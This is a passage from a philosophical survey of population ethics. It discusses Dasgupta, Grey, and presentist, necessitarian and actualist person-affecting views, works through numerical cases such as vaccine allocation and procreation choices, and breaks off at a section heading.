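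In *Birth and Death*, Dasgupta starts from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's version of the total view. An outside observer could use it to choose a population from nothing, which Dasgupta calls the Genesis Problem. But in practice, people who are already alive make the decisions about population. The economist Maskin, in *Commentary on Partha Dasgupta's Birth and Death*, agrees that this changes the relevant point of view. He explains that Dasgupta adapts the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's agent-centred prerogative, which allows people to give their own concerns more weight than an impartial observer would. Dasgupta extends it from a single agent to everyone now alive.

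In the simplest version of the model, as Maskin restates it, the existing people choose how many new people to create, and everyone then shares the available output equally. In choosing, they add up everyone's well-being, giving full weight to their own and less weight to the new people's. Suppose there are 20 existing people and resources are limited, so that each person's well-being is 12 minus a tenth of the population. The best choice then depends on the weight as follows.

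| Weight on new people | New people created | Well-being of each person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1/4 | 10 | 9 |
| 1 (total view) | 40 | 6 |

With a weight of one quarter, creating ten people gives 180 for the existing people and 22.5 for the new ones. The sum is 202.5, slightly more than the 200 the existing people would have if they created nobody. The total view would accept a much larger loss of living standards in return for more lives.

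Equal sharing serves the same purpose as the first stage of the earlier procedure. Dasgupta's parents know in advance that they will want to share equally with any children they have, so they never plan to create people and then keep the larger share for themselves. In this simple model, the rule also avoids the continual growth that was a problem for Singer's principle. Once the ten new people have arrived, there are thirty people who count one another fully. Creating another person would add a quarter of about 8.9 units, or roughly 2.2, but each of the thirty would lose a tenth of a unit, or 3 in total, so they stop.

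Even under the two-stage procedure, the reversal can return when there is a third generation. Suppose Eva is the only person alive. If she has no child, her well-being will be 10. If she has a son, Finn, and he has no children, they will each be at 9. If Finn then has a daughter, Gina, Eva will be at 11, Finn at 2 and Gina at 9. These are three different populations with one option each, so the first stage eliminates nothing. When t is 0, Eva chooses the plan with all three people because that gives her the most well-being. After Finn is born, he and Eva compare their joint total of 18 without Gina to 13 with her, and decide against having her. Eva ends with 9, but would have had 10 without a child. The first stage makes the deciders treat everyone in a given population fairly, but it does not account for a later decision about whether to create more people.

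Dasgupta uses game theory to handle an indefinite series of generations. Each generation chooses only the size of the next one, and he looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which each generation does the best it can given what the others choose. Maskin agrees that people today should not try to set the population of distant generations, but he recommends a different solution, subgame-perfect equilibrium. In Dasgupta's solution, the current generation takes later choices as given, although those choices would probably change if it chose differently. Maskin wants the current generation to work out how its successors would respond to each option. Eva would then foresee that she and Finn will not want Gina, compare 10 with 9, and have no child.

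Dasgupta also replies to critics who had called the theory incoherent because it gives no binary relation between states of affairs, meaning that it doesn't rank one state as simply better than another. He answers that this would be incoherent only if one evaluated states of affairs "from nowhere". It is essential to his theory that people judge from within a state of affairs and that it matters which one they occupy. The family of three can rank a above c and the family of four c above a without contradicting each other, just as two travellers in different places can differ about which town is nearer.

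The reply answers the charge of contradiction, but it does less to answer Broome's worry about the parents, who belong to both families and have to decide which ranking to act on. Equal sharing settles the question in favour of c, but only because Dasgupta adds an assumption about what parents will want. The weights on their own still favour a.

Dasgupta used global statistics to get a sense of what the theory would recommend. The theory favours a smaller population than Sidgwick's utilitarianism does, with a higher standard of living. It also leads him to regard each generation as a trustee of the capital it inherits. Maskin points out that the population would be larger if each family decided for itself and gave most weight to its own children, because families would pay less attention to the burdens their children impose on others.

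### Grey's retroactive constraints

William Grey also thought that moral judgements about future people depend on when one makes them, but he did not give existing people extra weight. In *Possible Persons and the Problems of Posterity* (1996), he wanted to reconcile the common beliefs that future people have a right to a decent environment and that nobody has a right to be brought into existence. He proposed impersonal principles "subject to retroactive person-affecting constraints".

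Grey thinks that Parfit's puzzles come from mixing the points of view of different times. Before a community chooses whether to conserve or deplete its resources, "that generation" can refer only to whoever will live later. After the choice, it can refer to a definite group. A principle that guides the choice must therefore use the first, impersonal description, under which the community should conserve, because whoever lives later will be better off. If the community depletes its resources instead, definite people will eventually suffer the results. They can then object on their own behalf, but only retroactively, since the act took place before they existed.

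The constraint is meant to stop the impersonal principle from demanding too much. A plain rule to increase happiness leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population with excellent lives there is a better one made up of far more people whose lives are barely worth living. Grey says that the eventual effects on people are what matter. If a couple have no child, nobody will ever exist who could object, so the couple owe nothing to the child they might have had. Obligations to future people hold only if there will be such people. Grey compares a reckless policy to shooting an arrow into a thicket. The archer is lucky if the arrow hits nobody, and the people who adopted the policy are lucky if a comet ends human life before the policy harms anyone, but this luck doesn't make either act less reckless.

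The people who live with depletion would not have existed without it, but Grey argues that they can be glad to exist and still condemn the policy. His own grandparents would not have met without the First World War, and he sees no inconsistency in being glad to be alive and regretting the war. He says the victims' existence does not justify the community's choice, because it was not a relevant fact when the community chose. To test this, he imagines that God offers to rewind history by 200 years and let humanity treat the planet properly, which would mean that none of us ever lived. Grey thinks we should accept that our interests would not count from that earlier point of view.

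This explains how the victims can regret the policy, but it does not show that the policy wronged them. Grey's legal example does not show this either. He imagines secretly burying toxic waste on land that someone later buys. He could not defend himself by saying that the buyer was not yet born, or that someone else would have bought the land if it had been clean. That seems right, but this buyer might well have lived anyway, on safer land, so the waste may have made her worse off. The people in the depletion case had no such alternative. Grey calls their state "dispreferred", which suggests that a person can have a complaint about her condition even if she could not have had a better one. He would need to explain why such a complaint has force when her life is well worth living.

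The two parts of the proposal might work together in Broome's family example. If a complaint is the amount by which someone could have been better off, the second child could complain of losing 3 units in a. The first child could complain of losing 1 unit in b and 2 in c, since she would have had 6 in a. Grey gives no rule for weighing complaints, but if the parents choose the option with the smallest complaint, they stop at one child, as they do on Dasgupta's procedure with a low weight. In a′ the second child has no complaint on this measure, because she could not have been at level 4. Grey can then use the impersonal description instead. Before conception the parents can think of her only as their second child, whoever that turns out to be, so they have the same reason to avoid a′ as to avoid a.

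## Presentism and necessitarianism told apart, 2000 to 2017

Dasgupta gave priority to the people alive when a population decides, and Singer to the people who will exist whatever is decided. In ordinary speech both groups are "existing people", and some philosophers switched between the two meanings without noting the difference. Greaves gives the example of David Heyd, who made presentist-sounding remarks in a 1988 article but elsewhere in it stated what seem to be the same ideas in necessitarian terms. In 1992 he defended necessitarianism explicitly.

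In his doctoral thesis, *Future Generations*, Arrhenius (2000) discussed theories that count people's welfare differently depending on "the temporal location or the modal features of their lives". Presentism distinguishes people by temporal location, while necessitarianism distinguishes them by a modal feature, namely whether they would exist whichever option the agent took. In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) kept Arrhenius's names for the four readings and defined each by the people it does not count, whom he calls "extra".

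Everyone alive today exists at some time on every option open today, so a necessitarian counts everyone a presentist counts. She also counts the dead and anyone whose future birth is already certain. Births make a much bigger difference to verdicts than the dead, who seldom affect them because usually nothing can change how well a finished life went. But suppose that breaking a promise to a dying author would make her life go worse even if it were broken after her death. Once she dies, a presentist has no reason to keep the promise for her sake, but a necessitarian still does.

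### People soon to be born

Suppose a clinic must decide in March who will get its only dose of a vaccine in December. Nora is alive and would gain 2 units of lifetime well-being from it. Omar will be born in June whatever the clinic does, and would gain 10. In March a presentist reserves the dose for Nora, by 2 to 0. In December, when Omar is six months old, she thinks he should have it instead, by 10 to 2, although she has learned nothing new. A necessitarian reserves the dose for Omar in March and has no reason to change her mind.

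Beckstead gives a medical example of the same problem. Some programmes stop mothers from passing HIV to children who are already born, and others protect children who are not yet born. Presentists must prefer to protect the children already born, even if protecting the unborn would prevent significantly more infections.

He raises this in a note on a case of Parfit's in which presentism at first seems to do better than necessitarianism. A health service can afford only one of two programmes. The first would test pregnant women for a condition that would handicap the children they are carrying, and treat it. The second would test women who intend to conceive for a different condition, which would handicap any child conceived now but disappears within two months, and advise them to wait. Each programme would result in 1,000 fewer handicapped children, and Parfit thought them equally good. A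 necessitarian prefers to treat the pregnant women, because their children will exist under either programme, whereas the women who wait will have different children. A presentist who thinks that a fetus is not yet a person ranks the programmes equally, as Parfit does. But she does so only because she counts none of the children, so their interests give her no reason to fund either programme.

Greaves objects to presentism with a starker case. It compares two futures whose people have not yet been born. In one, everyone has a blissful life, and in the other, the same number of different people have hellish lives. Presentism ranks the two futures equally. But a necessitarian does not count these people either, because none of them would live in both futures. The case is an objection to presentism alone only if the same people would live in both.

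A presentist can reply that people alive today care about their descendants and would hate to leave them in hell. Beckstead considers a similar answer about extinction. If terrorists released a virus that sterilised everyone, they would frustrate many people's wish for children. But suppose everyone freely decides to have no children, nobody minds, and everyone alive ends up slightly better off. Beckstead thinks this would still be bad. A presentist may disagree, and Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, observes that people seem to have strongly opposed intuitions about how important it is to avoid extinction. The presentist's reply is weaker in Omar's case, because it would make his claim to the vaccine depend on whether anyone already alive happens to care about him.

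### Adding an option

Necessitarianism protects Omar only if he will be born on every option. Greaves objects that the ranking of two options can therefore change when a third becomes available. Suppose Rosa's contract with a fertility clinic commits them both to implanting a frozen embryo, which will certainly develop into a boy, Sami. During the pregnancy Rosa can take an unpleasant drug that would make his life much better. The clinic then amends the contract so that she may discard the embryo instead, though she badly wants a child.

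| Option | Rosa | Sami |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the drug | 10 | 2 |
| Take the drug | 9 | 8 |
| Discard the embryo (amended contract only) | 5 | does not exist |

Under the original contract, Rosa and Sami exist on both options, and a necessitarian favours taking the drug, by 17 to 12. Under the amended contract, only Rosa exists on every option. The scores become 10 for refusing the drug, 9 for taking it and 5 for discarding the embryo, so a necessitarian now favours refusing the drug. Rosa was never going to discard the embryo, but the offer leaves Sami 6 units worse off. Presentism favours refusing the drug under either contract, and comparativism favours taking it under either.

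The necessitarian class can only grow over a series of foreseen choices, as it did when the valley authority opened the land and Cleo joined the class. But an unforeseen option can shrink it. A government could therefore weaken the claims of future people by creating a way to prevent their births, even if it never used that method.

Some philosophers regard dependence on the available options as a strength. Arrhenius proved in his thesis that no theory of population can satisfy a certain set of conditions, each of which looks hard to deny, and other philosophers have proved similar results. These proofs link comparisons between pairs of outcomes until they produce a contradiction. Greaves reports the reply that the links hold only if the ranking of two outcomes never depends on what else is available. If it sometimes does, a satisfactory theory may still be possible. She cites Christopher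 Meacham in particular as defending this approach.

There are also less technical reasons to accept some dependence on the menu. Broome thought that parents treat a second child badly only if they could have done better for her. On several theories that build on this idea, we should minimise harm, where a person is harmed by the amount her life falls short of the best life she could have had. Rosa harms Sami by 6 if she refuses the drug, and harms herself by 1 if she takes it or by 5 if she discards the embryo. She should therefore take the drug under either contract.

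A necessitarian cannot easily use this defence. If Rosa passes up an option that would be better for Sami, he has a stronger complaint. But discarding the embryo does nothing for him, so it is hard to see why the option of discarding it should weaken his claim to the drug.

Harm-minimising theories face a different problem when options are added. Suppose a couple can have no child or a child at level 90. Having her harms nobody. If they could also raise her to 100 at some sacrifice to themselves, leaving her at 90 involves a harm of 10, so on these theories having no child now looks better than having her at 90. Greaves finds it implausible that parents have a reason to avoid creating such a good life merely because it could have been better.

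### How many people will exist whatever we do?

As Thomas notes, practically everything we do may affect who eventually exists. A person belongs to the necessitarian class only if they exist on every option, so the class shrinks further as options are added. Suppose a girl who will be born in three years under a government's current plan has a 90% chance of being born under any given alternative, independently of the others. Her chance of belonging to the class is 90% with one alternative, about 35% with ten, and about 0.5% with fifty.

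A real government has far more than fifty alternatives, and even with one, the chance that a particular person born a century from now would exist either way is close to zero. On long-term questions like climate policy, a necessitarian therefore gives nearly the same advice as a presentist and faces the full non-identity problem.

A necessitarian might consider only the options an agent is seriously weighing. More future people would then count, but who counts would depend on how the agent frames the decision. A minister comparing two plans would have to protect some people whom a more thorough colleague, comparing twenty, could ignore.

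### Reduced weight

Both readings have moderate versions that are less harsh. The simplest multiplies the well-being of people outside the class by a constant w, like Dasgupta's t. A presentist then reserves the vaccine for Omar if 10w > 2, that is, if w is above one fifth. Under the amended contract, a necessitarian favours taking the drug if 9 + 8w > 10 + 2w, that is, if w is above one sixth.

Beckstead argues that no single weight gives plausible results everywhere. In the case he thinks most favours person-affecting views, a philanthropist can either restore the sight of ten blind people or pay couples to have ten children they would not otherwise have had. The children would enjoy sight and everything else in a good life, so the total view seems to favour paying the couples. Most people would rather cure the blind. If sight adds 20 units to a life and a whole good life is worth 80, a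 moderate view favours curing the blind only if the weight w is below one quarter.

Parfit's two medical programmes give a moderate necessitarian reason to raise w, the weight given to people whose existence depends on the choice. Suppose that testing pregnant women would now prevent only 500 handicaps, while advising other women to wait would still prevent 1,000. On the necessitarian reading, the comparison is between 500 and 1,000w. If w is below one half, a moderate necessitarian must prefer the testing programme, even though it prevents half as many handicaps. A similar problem arises if a disease will strike either now or later, and striking later would affect more people, whose identities depend on the choice. With a weight of one half, it would be better to let the disease strike later even if it then affected almost twice as many people.

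A weight near 1 makes the view hard to distinguish from the total view, and one near 0 brings back many of the problems of strict views. A weight of one half gives implausible answers about both the philanthropist and the medical programmes. Beckstead points out that even a weight of 1% would leave the far future very important, because so many people might live in it. For the donor choosing between work against malaria and work against nuclear war, the expected gains were 70 and 700 years of life respectively, so any weight above one tenth favours the work against nuclear war.

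A moderate view need not discount anyone. In 2003 Arrhenius described a suggestion by the ethicist Julian Savulescu that everybody's well-being should count in full, but that an outcome is worse if it contains people who are worse off than they could have been. Arrhenius showed that one version of this view avoids the circular rankings of strict comparativism. In his example of the x-, y- and z-people, each of the three outcomes has the same total well-being and one group that could have been 5 units better off, so they rank equally. In *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?* (2009), Arrhenius concluded that a version of comparativism that counts everyone but gives more importance to people who exist in both outcomes seems to have an advantage over impersonal theories, though it also has problems.

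### Full weight for miserable lives

A low weight is a particular problem when the new lives are bad. Suppose we must either create a child who will suffer terribly, at level −100, or leave someone already alive with a condition that lowers her wellbeing by 10. If the weight w is 0.05 for good and bad lives alike, the child's misery counts as only −5, which implies that we should create the child. Beckstead finds this very hard to believe. Even if creating happy people is less important than making existing people happy, creating a miserable person seems as bad as making an existing person miserable.

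Asymmetric versions avoid this result by never treating people whose lives are not worth living as extra. An asymmetric presentist counts a miserable child's suffering before the child is born, and an asymmetric necessitarian counts it even if the child's existence depends on the choice. Both can condemn the hellish future. But neither view gives a reason to choose excellent lives over lives barely worth living when neither group is in the counted class. Arrhenius used a version of the case modified in this way against asymmetric comparativism.

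It is also hard to explain why only bad lives should get this treatment. One proposal again appeals to complainants, since a miserable child would be a victim but a happy child who is never conceived would not. Beckstead replies that a happy child would be a beneficiary, while nobody is a beneficiary if a couple avoid having a miserable one. He argues that choices affecting a fixed group of people give no reason to care about victims rather than beneficiaries. Suppose Bob's welfare would be 5 and Tom's 15 in one outcome, and Bob's 20 and Tom's 10 in the other. Bob's complaint about the first outcome is 15, and Tom's about the second is 5. Counting benefits instead gives Tom 5 in the first outcome and Bob 15 in the second, so the second outcome is better either way.

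On a strict asymmetric view, a child's welfare can count against having her but never in favour. Suppose a mother can choose between a child whose life will certainly be neutral and one with a 99.99% chance of a flourishing life and a 0.01% chance of a life not worth living. The chance of flourishing counts for nothing, so the small risk decides the matter and she should choose the neutral life. The view also implies that a future in which nearly everyone has an excellent life is worse than extinction if it contains a few miserable people.

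A defender could apply the asymmetry to a child's overall prospects instead of to each possible result. The gamble is clearly good for the child on balance, so it would not be wrong. Beckstead answers that an act that might turn out badly and can never turn out well should not count as neutral. He also suggests changing the case so that a different child is born in each possible result. No single child then has good prospects overall, but the gamble still seems better than the neutral life.

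Giving good lives a small positive weight helps only when the risk is small. In another version of the mother's choice, the child has a 95% chance of a life at 100 and a 5% chance of a life at −100. If good lives get a weight of 0.05 and bad lives count in full, the expected value is

0.95 × 100 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 100 = −0.25

so the mother should still choose a neutral life. At these odds, the gamble is better only if good lives get a weight above about 0.053.

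### Existing people and possible people as separate subjects

Beckstead thinks that people can keep much of what attracts them to person-affecting views without excluding or discounting anyone. He proposes that a world is good or bad only insofar as it is good or bad for particular people in it. This principle is consistent with the total view and explains why a policy that benefits nobody has no value. Arrhenius had already pointed out that a similar principle gives no reason to treat people differently based on whether they exist in both outcomes being compared. Beckstead accepts as a drawback that his principle does not explain why the philanthropist should cure the blind.

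Some defenders of person-affecting views reply that their critics expect one theory to answer two questions: what would be best for people who exist or are sure to exist, and how to treat people we might create. On this approach, someone can devote most of her efforts to existing people and owe possible people only a minimum of consideration. She should not, for example, create a miserable child, or a much less happy child when having a happier one would take little effort. Common-sense morality treats parenthood in much the same way. A couple may remain childless, but if they have a child they must look after her. The theory for existing people is then not defective for failing to rank every possible population, because that was never its purpose.

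The reply has some force against the cases about distant futures, since even a minimal rule would forbid choosing hell over bliss when choosing bliss requires only a small sacrifice. But Greaves warns that we can't escape the impossibility theorems just by asking what we ought to do instead of which outcomes are better, because Arrhenius proved parallel theorems about what we ought to choose. Minimal rules demand less than those theorems assume, since they can permit many options without ranking them. However, Thornley has since argued that every person-affecting view faces problems about which people we may create, even if it concerns only what is permissible.

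The defenders must also decide which theory covers which people. In March, Omar is sure to exist but does not exist yet. If the theory for existing people covers only those now alive, the clinic owes him no more than minimal consideration, and it may be enough that he will have a decent life without the vaccine. If the theory also covers people who are sure to exist, he has the same claim as Nora. Sami has that claim too under Rosa's original contract, but he becomes only a possible person once she may discard the embryo.

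## Actualism and verdicts that depend on what is done

Actualism handles the cases of Omar and Sami without difficulty, because neither the passing of time nor an option that nobody takes can change who counts. Omar will in fact exist, so an actualist reserves the vaccine for him in March and still gives it to him in December. If Rosa is going to have Sami, he counts too, and the clinic's offer to discard the embryo does not weaken his claim to the drug.

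Parsons (2002), in *Axiological actualism*, turned Quine's proposed restriction into a ranking of whole outcomes. Under his "actuality principle", how two states of affairs compare depends only on how good each is for the people who actually exist. He used it to explain the intuition that a possible person's welfare can be a reason against creating her, but never a reason for it. If a couple have no child, no actual person has lost anything, however happy the child would have been. If they have a child who only suffers, she is actual, and things have gone worse for her than if she had never lived.

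This explanation assumes that a life can be better or worse for someone than never existing, which Narveson and Broome denied. Spencer (2021), in *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, defends the assumption by comparing interests with preferences. A man in agony can prefer a world in which he was never born, even though he would have no preferences there. Similarly, that world can serve his actual interests better than this one does. Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025), in *The Parent Trap*, suggest avoiding the dispute by adding up the well-being of actual people in each outcome, so that someone missing from an outcome adds nothing to its total.

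### One choice, two verdicts

Suppose an agent can press a button to create a happy woman, Joy, at level 50, and the choice affects nobody else. In a separate case, the button creates a miserable person, whom Spencer calls Misery, at level −50. In each case, an actualist judges pressing and not pressing by the people who exist given what the agent actually does.

| What the agent does | Actual people's total if she creates | Actual people's total if she does not | What she ought to do |
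|---|---|---|---|
| Creates Joy | 50 | 0 | Create Joy |
| Does not create Joy | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Creates Misery | −50 | 0 | Not create Misery |
| Does not create Misery | 0 | 0 | Either |

In each case the verdict depends on which option the agent chooses. This is called normative variance. Spencer defines it using C(a), the set of options that are permissible if the agent chooses a. A choice involves normative variance if C(a) differs from C(b) for some available options a and b.

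Actualism seems to deliver the asymmetry between happy and miserable children, because it implies that nobody who declines to create Joy does wrong and anyone who creates Misery does. But it also implies, as the last row of the table shows, that an agent who does not press the button could permissibly have created Misery, because he is then a merely possible person whose suffering does not count. This is hard to accept. Elizabeth Harman objected in 2004 that the wrongness of creating a miserable person does not depend on which world is actual.

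The results are worse when every option creates someone miserable. Suppose the agent must create either Alice or Bob, each at −10. If she creates Alice, only Alice counts, and creating Bob would have been better for Alice (0 rather than −10), so she ought to have created Bob. If she creates Bob, by the same reasoning she ought to have created Alice. Whichever option she takes is wrong, and the other is right. Gustafsson calls this a variance dilemma to distinguish it from an ordinary moral dilemma, in which all the options are wrong at once.

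Changing the numbers makes no difference. If Bob's welfare would be −100 and the agent creates Alice with welfare −10, the view still implies that the agent ought to have created Bob.

### Strong and weak actualism

The Alice and Bob case comes from Caspar Hare's *Voices from another world* (2007), where he distinguishes two ways of restricting morality to actual people. Strong actualism, the view applied so far, judges every option by how it affects the people who exist given the option the agent actually takes. Weak actualism judges each option by how it affects the people who would exist if the agent took that option.

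On weak actualism, creating Misery is wrong whether or not the agent creates her, because creating her would be worse for the person who would then exist. Not creating Joy is permissible whether or not the agent creates her, since without Joy there is nobody for whom not creating her is worse. The view therefore supports the asymmetry without normative variance. Campbell and Kaczmarek therefore think the name "weak actualism" is misleading, since the actual world plays no special part in the theory.

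Hare rejected both versions. An agent who accepts strong actualism and must create Alice or Bob knows before she decides that she will do the wrong thing. In a passage that Spencer quotes, Hare describes her as "weakly fated to do what you ought not to do". Weak actualism avoids this oddity because it implies that both options are wrong, whichever she chooses. But if creating Alice is wrong, she ought to create Bob, and if creating Bob is wrong, she ought to create Alice, so she ought to do both, which is impossible. Gustafsson reports that Hare faulted weak actualism for violating compelling principles of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. The view also implies that both options are wrong when Alice would be at −10 and Bob at −100, although creating Alice is plainly the lesser evil.

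### Is variance itself a fault?

Broome, as Spencer quotes him, found it "quite implausible that what one ought to do depends on what one does", and thought this enough to cast severe doubt on actualism. But Bykvist (2007), in *Violations of Normative Invariance*, argued that this dependence is not paradoxical in itself. He was troubled by cases in which an act would be wrong if the agent did it and refraining would be wrong if she refrained. He required a theory to leave at least one option that would be right if the agent took it. Strong actualism meets that requirement in the case of Joy but fails it in the case of Alice and Bob.

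Bykvist also considered an objection about deliberation. If the rightness of an act depends on whether the agent will do it, she has to know what she will do before she can work out what she ought to do, and by then she has nothing left to deliberate about.

Spencer accepts that variance limits what deliberation can achieve, but he doesn't think the limit matters much. An agent can still work out which options would be permissible if she took them, and reject the rest. Both options pass this test in the case of Joy, so she must simply pick one, like Buridan's ass between two equally good bales of hay. He also gives examples that don't involve creating people. Suppose a woman could adopt a boy, whose life she would greatly improve, or a girl, whose life she would improve slightly more. If she adopts the boy, he is her son. Parents may give their own child a smaller benefit rather than a larger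 one to someone else's, so adopting the boy is permissible only if she does it.

Spencer's reply is convincing where every option would be right if the agent took it, because she then can't go wrong, even though she gets no help in choosing. The reply does not defend strong actualism's verdicts on Misery or on Alice and Bob, and Spencer does not think anyone should defend them.

### Two repairs

Cohen (2019), in *An Actualist Explanation of the Procreation Asymmetry*, keeps strong actualism as an account of what is objectively permissible and adds a separate standard for agents who do not yet know what they will do. Cohen shows that if such an agent applies strong actualism by estimating how likely she is to take each option, her verdicts are unstable. If she thinks there is an even chance that she will create Misery, then there is an even chance that creating him is wrong, so she decides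 against it. But as she becomes surer that she won't create him, creating him becomes more likely to be permissible, and the case against it weakens.

Cohen's solution is to assess each option on the supposition that the agent takes it. An act can fall short of what is permissible by a greater or smaller degree, and

expected permissibility of an act = sum over worlds W of (degree to which the act is permissible relative to W) × (probability of W, given that she does the act)

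An act is subjectively permissible if no alternative has a higher expected permissibility. If the agent creates Misery, she should expect an actual person to be 50 units worse off than he could have been. She should expect no such loss if she doesn't create him, so she ought not to create him. Not creating Joy involves no expected loss either, so it is permissible. When she must create Alice at −10 or Bob at −100, she ought to create Alice.

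Campbell and Kaczmarek remain troubled, because an agent who follows this advice and creates Alice still knows that this will be objectively wrong and that creating Bob would have been objectively right. Cohen says that his subjective standard gives the same verdicts as the theory that we should minimise harm, and so has the same difficulty with the child at level 90 whose parents could have raised her to 100. He sees an advantage in having two standards, because parents often feel that it would have been wrong, in a sense, not to have had their happy child, even though they were free not to have her. On his account, now that the child exists, having no child would have been objectively impermissible, but it was subjectively permissible when they decided.

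Spencer changes the theory of permissibility itself. He thinks strong actualism goes wrong only in granting what he calls elusive permissions, which the agent would lose by using them. The permission to create Misery is elusive because the agent has it only if she does not create him. Spencer proposes that a fact can make an act permissible only if the fact would still hold if the agent did the act. He argues that the same principle applies to beliefs. If a woman's record suggests that she would be a good politician, but her believing this would be strong evidence that she would be a bad one, the record does not entitle her to believe it.

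The result is stable actualism. An option stably maximises value if it is best, or equal best, both for actual people and for the people who would exist if the agent took it. If any options do so, those and only those are permissible. If none does, as with Alice and Bob, the theory gives no verdict, and Spencer describes two ways to complete it. Under hardline actualism, every option is then impermissible. Under hierarchical actualism, the options with the least regret are permissible. An option's regret is how much worse it is, for the people who would exist if the agent took it, than the available option that is best for them.

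| Choice | Strong actualism | Weak actualism | Cohen's subjective standard | Hierarchical actualism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy at 50, or nobody | Must create Joy if she does; otherwise either | Either | Either | Must create Joy if she does; otherwise either |
| Misery at −50, or nobody | Wrong to create him if she does; otherwise either | Wrong to create him | Wrong to create him | Wrong to create him |
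| Alice at −10, or Bob at −10 | Must create whichever one she does not | Both wrong | Either | Either |
| Alice at −10, or Bob at −100 | Must create whichever one she does not | Both wrong | Must create Alice | Must create Alice |

Under stable actualism, the verdict in the first row still depends on what the agent does. If the agent creates Joy, it would have been wrong not to. Spencer thinks our attitudes to past choices fit this pattern, since it is appropriate to be glad that one created Joy, but if one did not, there is no call for gladness or regret.

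### Better and worse lives

None of this solves the non-identity problem. In Thornley's choice between creating Amy at level 1 and Bobby at level 100, strong and stable actualism both imply that the agent ought to create whichever one she actually creates. If she creates Amy, then Amy is the only new person who counts, and creating Bobby would have been worse for Amy. By the same reasoning, Clare, who will not wait two months, has done what she ought to do.

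Spencer regards this as part of the drawback of a person-affecting view, but he also questions the intuition that the agent must create the happier person. If she decided about Amy and Bobby separately, the asymmetry would allow her to create Amy and allow her not to create Bobby. He finds it puzzling that doing both should be wrong when the two decisions become one. This argument assumes that permissible choices remain permissible when combined, and that an option remains permissible when others are removed. Spencer calls both principles plausible but not certain. Anyone who is sure that Clare ought to wait can reject one of these principles or reject the asymmetry.

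Richard Yetter Chappell takes the latter course. In *Stable Actualism and Asymmetries of Regret* (2021), a blog post replying to Spencer, he holds that we have a reason to bring good lives into existence. He would explain the priority of existing people by a modest partiality towards those who are actual regardless of the choice. This position is closer to the moderate views that discount possible people than to a view that excludes them.

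### The Parent Trap

Campbell and Kaczmarek raise a further objection to strong, weak and stable actualism. Wilma has a genetic disease that would make any child of hers miserable. She wants a child so much that having even a miserable one would make her better off. She could first take a cure, which would give her daughter Pebbles a happy life but would be very expensive and badly damage Wilma's health. These numbers fit their calculations.

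| Option | Wilma | Pebbles |
|---|---|---|
| Remain childless | 10 | does not exist |
| Have Pebbles without the cure | 12 | −1 |
| Take the cure and have Pebbles | 2 | 10 |

If Wilma remains childless, only she counts. It would have been best for her to have Pebbles without the cure, which would have given her 12 rather than 10, so on strong and weak actualism she has acted wrongly. If she has Pebbles without the cure, both count, and taking the cure would have been better, by 12 to 11. She does what is best for the people who exist only if she has Pebbles and takes the cure. She can therefore avoid wrongdoing only by having a child and ending up 8 units worse off than if she had stayed childless.

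Stable actualism does not help Wilma. If she remains childless, no option stably maximises value, so all three are wrong on hardline actualism. On hierarchical actualism, remaining childless has a regret of 2, having Pebbles without the cure has a regret of 1, and taking the cure has none, so she must take the cure.

This is a surprising result for theories whose main attraction was that they do not require anyone to have happy children. Remaining childless is wrong only because Wilma could have done better for herself by having a miserable child, which would also have been wrong. Campbell and Kaczmarek describe a case with the same structure that could arise in ordinary life, in which a couple in a poor country would be happier with a child than without one. If they could send the child to relatives in a rich country, where she would gain more than they would lose by missing her, these theories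 would require them to have her and send her away.

A defender might answer that Wilma may give extra weight to her own well-being. But suppose somebody else makes the decision, and Wilma is a stranger to them. It seems just as odd to require that person to create Pebbles at Wilma's expense.

Cohen's subjective standard may escape the objection. If it agrees with harm minimisation, as he says, then the harms to compare are 2 to Wilma if she remains childless, 11 to Pebbles if Wilma has her without the cure, and 10 to Wilma if she takes the cure. Remaining childless does the least harm, so the subjective standard permits it, although it is still wrong by Cohen's objective standard.

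Campbell and Kaczmarek also try two new completions of stable actualism. One permits every option when none stably maximises value. The other permits an option in that situation if its only fault is losing to an option that itself loses to another. Both allow Wilma to remain childless. But suppose Wilma would be at level 10 without a child, and her only alternative is to have a child at −100, which would raise her own level to 11. If she has no child, only she counts, and having the child would have been better. If she has the child, both count, and having no child would have been better. Neither option stably maximises value and each loses to the other, so both completions permit Wilma to create the child.

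Other explanations of the asymmetry appeal to complaints but do not depend on who is actual. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, holds that suffering in a future life gives us a reason that can make creating that life wrong, because the person living it would have a complaint against our act. Happiness gives a different kind of reason, which can make creating someone permissible but never required. If happiness could not make creation permissible, six months of suffering could make it wrong to create an otherwise happy life of sixty years. Pummer also uses this difference to address the non-identity problem, arguing that we can be required to create people who would suffer less instead of different people who would suffer more. As Thornley points out, the idea that only people who exist can complain does not by itself settle what to do when we could create more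 than one person.

### Variance and reversal

A view has the defect of normative variance when what it recommends at a given time differs between two possible histories. This is distinct from a reversal of verdict, a defect in which the view's recommendation changes between two times in the same history.

Reversal over time and variance can each occur without the other. Necessitarianism's verdict on the valley reverses once the land is open, but its recommendation today is the same whatever the authority is going to do, so there is no variance. Actualism's recommendation today depends on whether the authority is going to open the land, but if the authority does open it, the recommendation is the wall both now and thirty years later. Under actualism, an official may still change her view of what the authority ought to do, but only after learning something new about what it will do.

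The two defects also cause different problems. Broome's parents could follow their own ranking at each stage and still end up with the option they had ranked last, and they had a reason to stop their later selves from interfering. The valley authority has no such reason if it accepts actualism, because it can carry out whichever of the two plans it chooses and look back on it with approval. But actualism gives it no guidance about which to choose. This is a minor problem when both options would be right if taken, and a severe one when both would be wrong.

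Variance can still come close to a reversal when choices are made in sequence. Suppose that Dov would never be born, even if the authority kept the land empty. If the authority is going to keep it empty, only Ada and Ben count. Opening the land without a wall then scores 17, opening it with a wall 16, and leaving it empty 15, so the authority ought to open the land and never build the wall. But if it opened the land, Cleo would be actual, and it ought to build the wall, which would score 25 against 18 for not building it. The recommendation does not change within either history, because an authority that leaves the land empty never has to decide about a wall. Yet actualism recommends the plan without a wall only if the authority is not going to follow it. Gustafsson's sequential cases rely on this feature.

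## Tests by sequences of choices

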